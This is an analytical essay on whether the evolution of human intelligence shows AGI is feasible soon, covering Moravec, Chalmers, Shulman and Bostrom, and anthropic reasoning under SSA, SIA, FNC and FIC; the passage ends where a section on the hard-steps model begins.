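# What the evolution of human intelligence shows about the difficulty of AGI

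## The argument from evolution and its premises

According to the evolutionary argument about artificial intelligence, blind natural selection produced human intelligence, so engineers, who can plan ahead, can probably produce it too, and before long. The argument is hard to fault as a proof that AGI is possible, because human brains exist and a physical process built them. It is also used, more ambitiously, as evidence of how difficult AGI is to build, and therefore of when it might arrive. This use faces the objection that only creatures whose evolution produced intelligence can draw the inference, however unlikely that outcome was.

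Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means an AI system that matches or exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains of interest. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) use nearly this definition in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*. They add that no system is likely to match human level exactly in every field, since software is already superhuman in many. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, instead mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes a term that once belonged to technical papers and has since slipped in meaning. In September 2026 Jensen Huang of NVIDIA declared that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent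 Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. When the term is used this loosely, the argument's conclusion could count as already confirmed or as decades away, depending on who is speaking.

Natural selection works as a kind of search. Organisms vary, offspring inherit much of the variation, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Each genome is in effect a trial design, scored by its reproductive success (fitness). Biologists picture the scores as a landscape in which similar genomes lie side by side and height stands for fitness. Selection moves a lineage uphill in small steps, regardless of what peaks lie beyond. It can lead from a worm's nerve net to a human brain if a chain of small improvements connects them, but a lineage needs luck to cross a wide valley of less fit genomes. The wiki of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety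 research, compares evolution to a drunkard's walk. The comparison fits mutation, which has no direction, better than selection, which keeps what works.

### Moravec, Chalmers and the example of flight

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec thought that AI research was disappointing mainly because it lacked computing power. He estimated that the PDP-10, a standard laboratory computer of the time, was 1.6 million times less powerful than the human visual system, and he believed that electronics could close a gap of about a million times in a decade. He expected intelligence to follow from this added power because intelligent animals had evolved separately among vertebrates and molluscs. These examples, he wrote, "should give us great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order".

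Moravec compared building intelligent machines to developing heavier-than-air flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible long before people built aeroplanes. Early attempts failed because the machines had too little power for their weight, and he joked that with enough power even a shingle will fly. Once engineers had machines that flew badly, they could improve them by experiment, and within a few decades their aircraft far surpassed birds.

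Moravec also proposed an explanation for how a blind process could get so far. Finding the best assembly of parts by trial takes a number of trials that grows exponentially with the number of parts. If a device has twelve parts and each part comes in ten varieties, a full search covers 10^12 combinations. If the designer instead settles four subassemblies of three parts each, one after another, the search covers only 4,000 combinations. Moravec argued that evolution worked in such stages, from amino acids through proteins and cells to organs and animals, and that technology can do the same. This saving depends on each subassembly being useful by itself. If the intermediate stages bring no advantage, selection cannot favor them, and the number of trials needed again grows exponentially.

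*Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976), a reworked text dated July 1976 and 1978, softened "in short order" to a time span like that of other technological accomplishments. It also made explicit the strong principle underlying the argument, which is that designing something as good as what we find in nature cannot be impossibly difficult, and that if a device is too difficult for our technology, we should not expect to find it in the living world either. Most of the later dispute is about whether that principle is justified.

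*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) was a sceptical reply to his first draft, written within weeks. It is apparently by the AI pioneer John McCarthy, whose initials are on the computer file. The commenter shared Moravec's general optimism but not his reasons. He doubted that the ideas of the day would guarantee human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He noted that evolution cannot reach some possible designs, so the mechanisms found in animals are a poor guide to what engineers should build. He also remarked that evolution had apparently spent most of its two billion years (Moravec's figure) on the lower levels of life, perhaps on single cells that did not yet reproduce sexually. If anything, this supports optimism about AGI, because engineers who already have working computers do not need to repeat that stage.

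Engineers built flying machines without repeating evolution's search, which answers one bad objection. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, an imagined sceptic of flying machines points out that evolution took billions of generations of billions of individuals to produce birds, and suggests that engineers may have to breed flying machines in the same way, adjusting the blueprints after each generation of crashes. But the comparison with flight is weakest where the evolutionary argument needs it. Flight evolved at least three times on Moravec's own list, each time in a lineage that is not ours, and people could have wondered about flight even if bats had never evolved. Human-level intelligence is known to have evolved only once, and everyone who asks how difficult it is belongs to the species in which it evolved.

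The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution produced it, then we can produce AI before long. If both are true, there will be AI before long unless a disaster, a lack of will or deliberate prevention stops it. Chalmers used "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is a lower bar than AGI as defined above, and "before long" to mean within centuries. He defended the second premise by arguing that evolution worked without intelligence or forethought, so people, who have both, should be able to produce human-level intelligence much faster.

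Chalmers saw that one could resist the argument by holding that evolution needed an enormous amount of luck, so he added the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. This makes the second premise more plausible, but the first is no longer a plain fact of natural history. Chalmers acknowledged that anyone who suspects extraordinary luck will now reject the first premise. Fossils showing that humans evolved will not change that person's mind. He still judged the first premise plausible.

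His expectations were more modest than Moravec's. He would have been surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he put its chance of arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one half. He thought the main bottleneck was finding the right algorithms, whereas Moravec thought it was hardware. The argument from evolution is therefore compatible with very different views of what remains to be done.

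### Two versions with a shared premise

Shulman and Bostrom separated two arguments that earlier writers had run together. They called one the argument from problem difficulty. It treats evolution's success as a sign that the search for intelligence is not very hard, whatever method the engineers use. With the wording adapted, its steps are these:

- Premise 1: Evolution produced human intelligence.
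- Premise 2: If so, then human intelligence is non-hard for evolution to produce.
- Premise 3A: If it is non-hard for evolution, then building AGI is not extremely difficult for engineers.
- Premise 4A: If building AGI is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before long.
- Conclusion: Engineers will probably build AGI before long.

The other is the argument from evolutionary algorithms, programs that generate many candidate solutions, score them, and vary and recombine the best. Here engineers rerun the search itself on fast computers:

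- Premises 1 and 2, as before.
- Premise 3B: Before long, computers will be fast enough to repeat, within a human timescale, as much optimization as natural selection carried out on the way to us.
- Conclusion: Before long, engineers will be able to evolve AGI on computers.

Nobody in this debate disputes premise 1. Premise 2 therefore amounts to the claim that evolution produces human-level intelligence on a fair proportion of planets with life, without extraordinary luck. Both versions of the argument depend on this claim, which is called the non-hard premise.

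Unless evolution's success on Earth shows that intelligence is not hard to evolve, premise 3A cannot be applied, and the argument from problem difficulty gets no support from that success. AGI might still be easy, because engineers need not work in small steps as evolution does, but that would require a separate argument. Shulman and Bostrom see a related danger in premise 3A itself, because some of its appeal comes from general confidence in human ingenuity, for which evolution provides no evidence. Someone confident enough to expect engineers to solve even the problems that defeat blind search does not need the evolutionary argument.

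This problem weakens the argument from evolutionary algorithms by increasing the amount of computation required. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the total amount of computation is measured in FLOP. Speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, which many authors write as "FLOPS". Japan's K computer, which Shulman and Bostrom cite as the most powerful machine of its day, ran at about 10^16 FLOP/s. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the K computer could have performed about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a year of continuous work. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^23 is seven orders of magnitude more than 10^16.

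Suppose that only one life-bearing planet in a million produces human-level intelligence. A single faithful rerun of Earth's history would almost certainly fail to produce it. Engineers would have to simulate about a million planets for each expected success, and simulating even one would take an enormous amount of computation. Premise 3B covers only the computation needed for one ordinary run, so it can support the argument only if one run, or a handful, is enough.

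### How hard could it have been?

Shulman and Bostrom describe two extreme possibilities. In Non-hard Intelligence, many simple and easily discovered algorithms for intelligence exist, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the most primitive nervous systems to brains like ours, and most planets with life also develop human-level intelligence. In Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so evolution needs extraordinary luck, and human-level intelligence evolves on only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so if Hard Intelligence is true, we should expect no other civilization within view, and probably none until far beyond it.

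Many possibilities lie between these extremes, including the one-in-a-million case above. Both scenarios also start from planets that already have life, so a very improbable origin of life would count against neither. And each links how easy the algorithms are to find with how often intelligence evolves on such planets. Intelligence might be rare even if the algorithms are easy to find, because complex cells are rare or because the benefits of a large brain don't usually justify the energy it uses. Evolution would then have faced obstacles that an engineer may not.

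Evidence shifts belief between such hypotheses according to Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds compare two hypotheses before the evidence is seen, and the posterior odds compare them afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Suppose that human-level intelligence arises either on 50% of life-bearing planets ("common") or on 1% of them ("rare"), and that an astronomer starts with odds of 1 to 4 for common against rare, a probability of 20%. She sends a probe to a random life-bearing planet, and it finds a civilization. That result is 50 times as probable if intelligence is common, so her odds rise to 50 to 4, or 12.5 to 1, which puts the probability of "common" at about 93%.

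We examine Earth because we evolved here, whereas the probe's planet was picked at random from the planets with life. Any astronomer who examines her home planet will find at least one intelligent species on it, whether such species are common or rare. If the evidence is only that an evolved observer finds intelligence on its home planet, its probability is 1 on both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 4.

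One objection to the argument from evolution concerns observation selection effects, which are biases that arise because only observers can gather evidence. Every evolved observer will find that evolution produced intelligence on its planet, however unlikely that was. The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth therefore does not by itself show that it was likely to evolve.

The next part covers the two main rules for reasoning from one's own existence, the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions, which disagree about whether the likelihood ratio is 1. The report then tests the non-hard premise against the timing of evolution, using the hard-steps model and its fit with Earth's history, and against other animals, since birds, octopuses, whales and elephants became intelligent independently of us. Premise 3A depends on which evolutionary transitions an engineer would have to repeat,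 how much of the human advantage over apes comes from culture, and whether engineers can find what evolution found. The computation that evolution performed and the record of artificial evolution bear on premise 3B. The part on priors and dates discusses "before long", which appears in premise 4A and both conclusions.

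## What our own existence can tell us: the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions

Suppose a universe contains a trillion planets with life. If one in ten produces human-level intelligence, a hundred billion civilizations arise. If only one in ten billion does, a hundred arise. Each of these civilizations finds that evolution produced such intelligence on its own planet, whichever rate is true, because of the observation selection effect.

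The success rate does affect how many civilizations there are, but the two main rules for reasoning from one's own existence disagree about whether that number matters. Shulman contrasted these rules in the slides for a talk, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* The self-sampling assumption (SSA) favours hypotheses on which a large proportion of observers have experiences like yours, while the self-indication assumption (SIA) favours hypotheses on which a large number of observers do.

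### God's Coin Toss

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), observers should reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers in their reference class. A reference class is a set of observers that includes you, such as humans, intelligent beings, or creatures with your memories. You assign equal probability to being each member of the class because you have no reason to think you are one rather than another, not because anyone was actually selected at random.

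SIA adds the principle that, other things being equal, the fact that you exist should lead you to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist over hypotheses on which few do. Shulman and Bostrom use "SIA" to mean SSA combined with this principle, and the term has that meaning here too. In their procedure, you first assign probabilities to the possible worlds in the ordinary way, then multiply each by the number of observers in that world whose situation you could not tell apart from your own. You then rescale the results so that they add up to 1, and divide each world's probability equally among those observers, since you might be any of them.

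Shulman and Bostrom compare the rules in a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room (1 to 10 after heads, 1 to 1,000 after tails) and cannot communicate with anyone else. You know all this, and then you discover that your room is one of the first ten. How probable is it that the coin landed heads?

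An SSA user starts with a probability of 1/2 for heads. Before anyone sees a room number, everyone is in the same position whichever way the coin fell, so existing in some room is no evidence about the coin. Finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms is evidence for heads, because everyone is in those rooms after heads, but only 10 in 1,000 people, or 1%, are after tails. The likelihood ratio is therefore 100 to 1, which raises the probability of heads to 100/101, or about 99%.

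If you use SIA, you start by treating tails as a hundred times as likely as heads, because tails puts a hundred times as many people in your position. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms multiplies the odds on heads by 100, so heads and tails become equally likely. You can also get this answer directly, because the first ten rooms hold ten people after either result.

| | Probability of heads before learning the room | Probability of heads after learning it is one of the first ten |
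|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

Each rule gives one answer in this table that seems intuitive and one that looks strange. Under SSA, learning your room number makes you almost certain how a fair coin landed, while under SIA you are almost certain it landed tails when all you know is that you exist.

### Three guesses about evolution

Evolution can take the place of the coin in this example. Suppose you give equal probability to three hypotheses: human-level intelligence arises on 1 in 10 life-bearing planets, on 1 in 10^10, or on 1 in 10^1000. Suppose also that the number of life-bearing planets is the same under all three hypotheses, and large enough that a few civilizations exist even under the third.

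If the reference class consists of evolved observers with human-level intelligence, then under every hypothesis all its members find that evolution succeeded on their planets. The likelihoods are therefore all 1, and SSA leaves the probabilities unchanged. SIA weights each hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers like us that would exist if it were true. The weights are 10^-1, 10^-10 and 10^-1000, and rescaling them gives the figures in the last column.

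| Success rate per life-bearing planet | Prior | After SSA (evolved observers) | After SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1/3 | 1/3 | all but about one part in a billion |
| 1 in 10^10 | 1/3 | 1/3 | about 10^-9 |
| 1 in 10^1000 | 1/3 | 1/3 | about 10^-999 |

Under SSA with this reference class, then, our existence gives the non-hard premise no support, while under SIA it gives so much that no fossil evidence could change the conclusion. Shulman and Bostrom give an example in which ordinary scientific evidence favours Hard Intelligence, their 1-in-10^1000 scenario, by a factor of 10^24. Someone who accepts SIA should still be willing to risk ten billion dollars to win one cent by betting that Hard Intelligence is false.

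Under SSA, natural history can still show how easily some traits evolve. Suppose you think it equally likely that echolocation, the sonar of bats and dolphins, exists on 1% or on 100% of the planets with observers. Human ancestors did not need echolocation, so a random observer might well live on a planet without it. Finding it on Earth therefore makes the 100% hypothesis a hundred times as likely as the other. Intelligence also evolved on Earth, but this does not show that it is about as easy to evolve as sonar, because observers can only find themselves on planets where intelligence exists. The same applies to any other step that observers require, such as the origin of life, complex cells, nervous systems or even the layout of the solar system. Any of these may have needed extraordinary luck. Under SSA, evidence about their difficulty has to come mainly from their timing and from abilities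 that evolved outside our own line of descent. Shulman remarks that these data shift an SSA user's probabilities only moderately, so the answer still depends heavily on the user's prior.

### Who belongs in the reference class?

The SSA column above depends on the choice of reference class. In God's Coin Toss, you could restrict the class to people who have discovered that they are in one of the first ten rooms. Every member of that class is in your situation whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2. Two people who accept SSA and have the same evidence can therefore disagree, with one assigning heads a probability of 99% and the other 50%.

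The choice matters just as much for evolution. Suppose the class includes every animal that has experiences, on every planet with life. Let p be the success rate, A the average number of animals on a life-bearing planet, and H the number of human-level observers on a planet that produces them. The fraction of the class with human-level intelligence is then

pH / (A + pH)

Animals vastly outnumber people, so the fraction is very close to pH/A, which is proportional to p. An SSA user who counts animals and then notices that she is human should multiply her three priors by almost the same factors as an SIA user, which leaves her nearly certain that intelligence is easy to evolve. Nobody has found an agreed rule for deciding what belongs in the class. One could exclude animals because they cannot wonder how hard intelligence was to evolve, but most humans never wondered about it either.

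SIA largely avoids the problem because the size of the reference class cancels out. Suppose a possible world contains R members of the reference class, and n of them are in a situation that you cannot distinguish from your own. Self-indication multiplies the world's probability by R, and self-sampling multiplies it by n/R, your chance of being one of the n. The product is n, whatever the value of R, provided that the class includes all n observers who share your evidence. You still have to decide who shares it, which is harder if some of them might be computer simulations.

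### The price of SIA and the case for it

Nick Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA is a thought experiment called the Presumptuous Philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. The physicists consider the theories equally plausible and are about to run a simple experiment that will decide between them. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely. If the experiment then favored the other theory, he would conclude that it had probably gone wrong. Most people find this absurd, but anyone who uses SIA to establish the non-hard premise reasons the same way about a question that biologists study.

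Infinite worlds make the problem worse. If you give any probability above zero to a world with infinitely many observers like you, SIA raises it to 1, because infinity outweighs every finite number. In an online discussion of Shulman and Bostrom's paper, a commenter blamed the careless use of infinity rather than SIA. The reply has some force, since SSA has trouble with infinity too: there is no obvious way to take a random sample from an infinite class. In an infinite universe, both rules need a measure, a way of weighing one infinite set of observers against another. If the measure counts observers per unit of volume, SIA again favours universes in which intelligence is common.

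SIA's defenders can reply that SSA has equally strange results, such as the Doomsday argument. This argument starts from your birth rank, your place in the order in which humans are born. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) puts it at about 50 billion for people alive today. Suppose the total number of humans who will ever live is either 100 billion or 100 trillion. Under SSA, your chance of having your particular rank is one divided by that total, so the rank is a thousand times as probable if the total is 100 billion. Someone who began with equal odds should now be almost sure that humanity will end fairly soon, without having learned anything about wars, diseases or asteroids. SIA avoids this conclusion because it first makes the larger future a thousand times as probable for containing a thousand times as many people, which exactly cancels the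 effect of the rank, as in God's Coin Toss. Several philosophers arrived at SIA while looking for a reply to the Doomsday argument.

A second line of support for SIA comes from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. After heads, they wake her on Monday only. After tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of it, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows the plan, but when she wakes she cannot tell which day it is. How probable should she think heads is? "Halfers" answer 1/2, because she always knew that she would wake up. "Thirders", among them the philosopher Adam Elga, answer 1/3, which is also the answer under SIA, since tails produces two wakings and heads only one. If the experimenters ran the procedure 1,000 times, about 500 wakings would follow heads and about 1,000 would follow tails. If she bets on heads at every waking,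 she breaks even on average only at odds that match a probability of 1/3.

Suppose the experimenters then tell her that it is Monday. A thirder's credence in heads rises to 1/2. The credence of a halfer who reasons by self-sampling rises to 2/3, because every heads waking is on a Monday and only half the tails wakings are. But the experimenters could toss the coin on Monday night, since they wake her on Monday either way. The halfer would then be 2/3 confident, before the toss, that a fair coin will land heads. This is hard to accept, and the Doomsday argument has the same structure.

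Shulman illustrates the intuition behind SIA with what he calls the experience lottery. A radio show tosses a coin, then calls one random number from the directory if it lands heads and a hundred if it lands tails. If your phone rings, you should think tails a hundred times as likely as heads. Nobody disputes this, but the listener exists either way and might not have received a call. Applying the same reasoning to our origin means treating existence like receiving a call, as though possible people were waiting and could be passed over. Sleeping Beauty also exists whichever way the coin lands. These cases show that SSA has serious problems of its own, but they do not settle whether existing is evidence in the same way that receiving a call is.

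### What an SIA user should make of an old planet and an empty sky

The figures in the table are based only on the fact that we exist. We also know that Earth was about 4.5 billion years old when humans appeared, and that we see no other civilizations. Under SIA, we count only observers who share all of this evidence, so the hypothesis that intelligence evolves as easily as possible is no longer the most favoured. If intelligence arose quickly and reliably, most civilizations would appear early in the lives of their planets, and few observers would find themselves on a planet as old as ours. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that SIA might therefore favour an intermediate difficulty, at which intelligence usually takes several billion years to evolve and arises on many but not all life-bearing planets.

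The absence of visible alien civilizations has a larger effect. If civilizations were common and some of them spread through space, they could have settled Earth before humans evolved or made themselves visible to us. The economist Robin Hanson used the term "Great Filter" for whatever combination of barriers explains why we see no expanding civilization. The barriers may lie in our past, for example if intelligence hardly ever evolves. They may also lie in our future, if interstellar travel is infeasible or civilizations destroy themselves before they attempt it.

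Expanding civilizations could be very rare and still fill much of the universe. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) models self-spreading machines, or anything else that moves from galaxy to galaxy and leaves no room for new observers. If they spread at a tenth of the speed of light and could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, about one launch per million galaxies would fill half the universe by today. At close to the speed of light, one per billion galaxies would be enough. Our observations therefore leave two broad possibilities, that civilizations able to expand are extraordinarily rare, or that civilizations are common but almost none expand.

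SIA strongly favours the possibility that civilizations are common and stay at home, because many more observers would then be looking at an empty sky. Suppose this possibility has a prior probability of only 0.1% but would contain a million times as many observers like us as the alternative. SIA would then shift the odds from 1 to 999 to about 1,000 to 1 in its favour. This supports the non-hard premise, because intelligence would evolve often, but it is bad for our own prospects because the filter would still be ahead of us.

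The combination of SIA and the Great Filter may also lower our confidence that anyone can build AI powerful enough for interstellar travel. Katja Grace, whose work on the subject Shulman and Bostrom cite, pointed out that advanced AI should be better than biological creatures at crossing interstellar distances, because a machine needs no air and can wait out a journey of ten thousand years. If civilizations regularly built such AI, the difficulty of space travel would not keep them at home. For an SIA user, the reasoning that suggests intelligence evolves easily therefore counts against one very capable kind of AI. How strongly it does so depends on the other explanations for the empty sky. If established civilizations forbid newcomers from doing anything visible, for example, powerful AI could be common and we would not see it.

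Shulman and Bostrom think the simulation argument may make Grace's point moot. If a computer simulation of a brain can be conscious and advanced civilizations run a great many such simulations, simulated people with our observations could outnumber unsimulated ones by many orders of magnitude. Someone who rejects SIA can doubt these assumptions. Under SIA, even a slight belief in them becomes near certainty, because they would add so many observers. Our empty sky might then be part of the simulation and be weak evidence about how far real civilizations spread.

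The simulation argument helps the case for AGI in one respect, since advanced AI would make it easier to create such huge simulated populations. But it weakens the support for the non-hard premise. If most observers like us are simulated, their number depends on how much computing material advanced civilizations control. Once civilizations are common enough to control most of it, additional civilizations add hardly any observers. In Kipping's model, one launch per 10^16 stars is enough to fill more than 99.9% of the universe at a tenth of the speed of light. Someone who accepts both SIA and the simulation argument therefore has little reason to think a universe with a civilization around every tenth star is more likely than one with a single expanding civilization per 10^16 stars.

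Shulman and Bostrom grant that under SIA intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but still conclude that the evolutionary argument seems to be "on firm footing" for SIA's defenders. They are right that SIA practically eliminates Hard Intelligence, but they overstate its support for the non-hard premise, which requires intelligence to evolve on a fair share of life-bearing planets. If life is common, one civilization per 10^16 stars is far too few to meet that requirement.

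### Conditioning on everything you know

In 2006, the statistician Radford Neal proposed replacing both rules with Full Non-Indexical Conditioning (FNC). You take all your evidence, including memories as minor as the name of your kindergarten teacher, and ask how probable it is under each hypothesis that someone with exactly those memories exists somewhere. The method is "non-indexical" because the evidence leaves out the fact that this someone is you. FNC needs no reference class because it involves no sampling.

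Brewer and colleagues work out what FNC implies for life in the universe, with a reasoner named Alice. Let there be N suitable sites, such as habitable planets. Let θ be the probability that life arises at a site, φ the probability that life there leads to conscious observers, and ε the tiny probability that the site then produces someone with precisely Alice's memories. The probability that Alice exists somewhere is

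1 − (1 − θφε)^N ≈ Nθφε

The likelihood is thus proportional to φ, the quantity at issue in the non-hard premise, and to θ. Suppose Alice begins with a log-uniform prior for each, giving every order of magnitude the same probability. Multiplying by the likelihood turns each prior into a uniform distribution between almost 0 and 1. Alice is now 99.9% confident that life arises on more than one suitable site in a thousand. Brewer and colleagues point out that she could reach this conclusion even if she had spent her whole life in a jail cell. They regard this as another case of the Presumptuous Philosopher, so they reject FNC.

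FNC therefore gives much the same answer as SIA for the non-hard premise, but only while Nθφε is small. If the universe is so large that someone with Alice's memories is almost sure to exist under every hypothesis, her existence no longer favours any of them.

Brewer and colleagues prefer a variant that Neal mentioned only briefly, Full Indexical Conditioning (FIC). Here the evidence is that Alice exists and also that she is the one "selected" from all the observers whose memories could have been the data. If the universe contains M observers, the probability that one of them is Alice is about εM, and the probability of selecting her is 1/M. The product is ε, whether M is ten or ten trillion. The only thing left to matter is whether M is at least 1:

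P(Alice exists and is selected) = ε × [1 − (1 − θφ)^N]

Alice can therefore rule out only those hypotheses on which the universe would probably contain no observers, where θφ is well below 1/N. Suppose there are 10^22 life-bearing planets in the universe. Of the three guesses about evolution, the rates of 1 in 10 and 1 in 10^10 each make observers practically certain, so both have a likelihood of almost 1. At 1 in 10^1000, the probability of even one civilization is about 10^-978, so Alice can reject that hypothesis. The other two are then equally probable. If the universe contains many more than 10^1000 such planets, she can't rule out any of the three. FIC can thus rule out the most extreme version of Hard Intelligence in a universe of modest size. But it doesn't help us choose between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10^10, and the non-hard premise depends on choices like that one.

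The rejection of Neal's result is a judgement about what is reasonable to believe in a jail cell. It has a drawback, because FIC keeps the factor of one over the total population that the Doomsday argument depends on. Brewer and colleagues accept this, and also that the last survivor of a catastrophe, if she knew she was the last, should lower her estimate of how many people had lived before her. They argue that any statistical method misleads someone who happens to have very unusual data.

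Their claim that the choice of reference class hardly matters is weaker. Their example is a prisoner who knows that Wales and the United States exist but not how many people live in each. She was born in Wales, so the likelihood of her evidence is proportional to the Welsh share of the two countries' combined population. If she started with a uniform prior for that share, her probability that Wales is the larger country rises from 1/2 to 3/4. If she treats herself as a random draw from a wider class, such as everyone in the United Kingdom and North America, she adds more proportions to the calculation but learns the same thing about Wales, as long as the class is large enough for the question.

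For the evolution of intelligence, however, widening the class changes the answer. If Alice imagines herself as selected from all animals rather than from conscious observers of her own kind, the selection term no longer cancels φ, so the likelihood is again proportional to φ, as in the SSA calculation with animals. Someone who asks what share of living worlds produces intelligence could argue that Brewer and colleagues' own rule requires this wider class. SSA and SIA would then still disagree, but the disagreement would be about who could have been selected.

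### Is life on Earth old evidence?

The astronomer Daniel Whitmire disputes the claim that the likelihoods are equal. He was responding to an argument about abiogenesis, the origin of life from non-living matter, that the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983. On Carter's view, life on Earth exists whether abiogenesis is easy or hard, so its probability is 1 on both hypotheses, and observing it leaves the prior unchanged. Whitmire (2022), in *Abiogenesis*, replied that this argument runs into the problem of old evidence, which the philosopher Clark Glymour raised in 1980. Anything we already know has a probability of 1, so if we put that number into Bayes' rule, no known fact could ever support a theory.

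Whitmire's remedy is to use the probabilities from before the event. Suppose a coin that is either fair or two-headed has landed heads three times. The three heads are now a fact, but before the tosses their probability was 1/8 if the coin was fair and 1 if it was two-headed. With equal priors, the probability that the coin is fair falls to 1/9. He treats a person's own conception the same way. If a couple's chance of conceiving in a year is 85% without contraception and 1% with it, and both cases are equally likely beforehand, your existence makes it about 99% probable that your parents used none. By the same reasoning, life on Earth was more probable before it began if abiogenesis is easy, so our existence is evidence that it is easy.

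Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, quantified this. How long abiogenesis takes depends on chemistry, while how long a planet stays habitable depends mainly on its star, and two timescales with unrelated causes will rarely be close to each other. To illustrate this, he found that only 38 of about 3,000 radioactive nuclides have half-lives within a factor of ten of one year. Abiogenesis is therefore probably either much faster or much slower than the habitable period. He took the probability of life on Earth to be about 1 if it is faster and below 1/10 if it is slower. With equal priors, this gives a probability of more than about 0.91 that it is faster. Whitmire also corrected the 2022 paper, which had used the two timescales to set the priors when they belong in the likelihoods.

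He is right that we should not handle old evidence by assigning it a probability of 1. But Carter's argument depends on the evidence being unavoidable for anyone who collects it, whether or not it is old. A person who tosses a coin can report tails, but nobody can report that life never began on their own planet. To make the coin case comparable, suppose that thousands of people sleep in separate rooms while someone tosses a coin three times for each of them. The coins are either all fair or all two-headed, and only the people whose coins land heads three times ever wake up. If you wake, SIA multiplies the odds in favor of two-headed coins by eight, while SSA with a reference class of woken people leaves the odds unchanged. Starting from the probabilities before the tosses does not settle which answer is right, because we still have to choose whether to count the evidence as "this particular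 sleeper wakes" or "someone wakes".

The conception analogy is persuasive for a separate reason. Some couples use contraception and others do not, and couples who use none have more children. A random person is therefore more likely to come from them, as an SSA user would agree. Abiogenesis is different because it is presumably equally difficult on all similar planets, so there is no mixed population to sample from. In 2025 Whitmire restated the analogy by asking whether conception is easy for humans in general, which removes the mixed population and lets an SSA user reject the conclusion. Whitmire mentions SIA as a separate and controversial argument for easy abiogenesis, but his own method seems to need something very like it.

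Other Bayesian studies of the same fact are less optimistic. Balbi and Lingam (2023), in *Beyond Mediocrity*, found that the single appearance of life on Earth places only weak limits on the probability of abiogenesis, and that the result depends most on the choice of prior. Brewer and colleagues likewise reach Carter's conclusion, except for universes that would probably have no observers.

Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, side with Whitmire and extend his reasoning from life to technological civilizations. They treat humanity as one recorded event in a count. If a model predicts an average of n active civilizations in the observable universe, the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−n). Requiring this probability to be at least 5% gives n a lower limit of 0.051. This is a weak limit, since with the roughly 2 × 10^22 stars that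 Baak and Snoek assume, it allows as few as one civilization per 4 × 10^23 stars. The choice of the observable universe is also questionable, because civilizations far beyond our horizon would reason in the same way about their own surroundings. A model that predicts very few civilizations in a region the size of our observable universe could still predict many in the universe as a whole.

Whitmire's argument therefore supports the non-hard premise less than it seems to. The premise concerns what happens on planets that already have life, so being right about abiogenesis would not establish it. His method would support the premise if applied directly to the evolution of intelligence, but only for readers already willing to treat their own existence as evidence in the way SIA does.

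### Bets instead of beliefs

Stuart Armstrong, formerly a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has argued that the debate may be wrong to focus on probabilities. His anthropic decision theory is about what people in such situations should do, given that others in the same position will reason the same way and make the same choice. Suppose that in God's Coin Toss, before anyone knows their room number, everyone is offered a ticket that pays one dollar if the coin landed tails. If one person buys, they all do. Someone who cares about the group's total winnings compares ten losses after heads with a thousand gains after tails, and so should pay up to 100/101 of a dollar. Someone who cares about the average winnings per person should pay no more than half a dollar. The first person acts as if SIA were true and the second as if SSA were, though both agree that the coin is fair.

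Shulman lists collective betting of this kind as one motive for adopting SIA. On Armstrong's view, it is a reason to act like an SIA user if you care about totals, but it does not settle what you should believe. Armstrong's theory implies that someone who cares about the total outcome across all civilizations should prepare for a world in which intelligence evolves easily, because many more civilizations are making the same decision in that world. But the non-hard premise is a claim about how often evolution succeeds, and a forecast of AGI needs a probability that this claim is true, which Armstrong's theory does not provide.

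## The hard-steps model: what the timing of our arrival implies

Every evolved observer will find that intelligence evolved on their planet, but some may appear soon after the planet becomes habitable and others shortly before it stops being so. When we arrived can therefore be evidence even for someone who accepts SSA with a reference class of evolved observers. Brandon Carter used this timing to argue that human-level intelligence is very hard to evolve.

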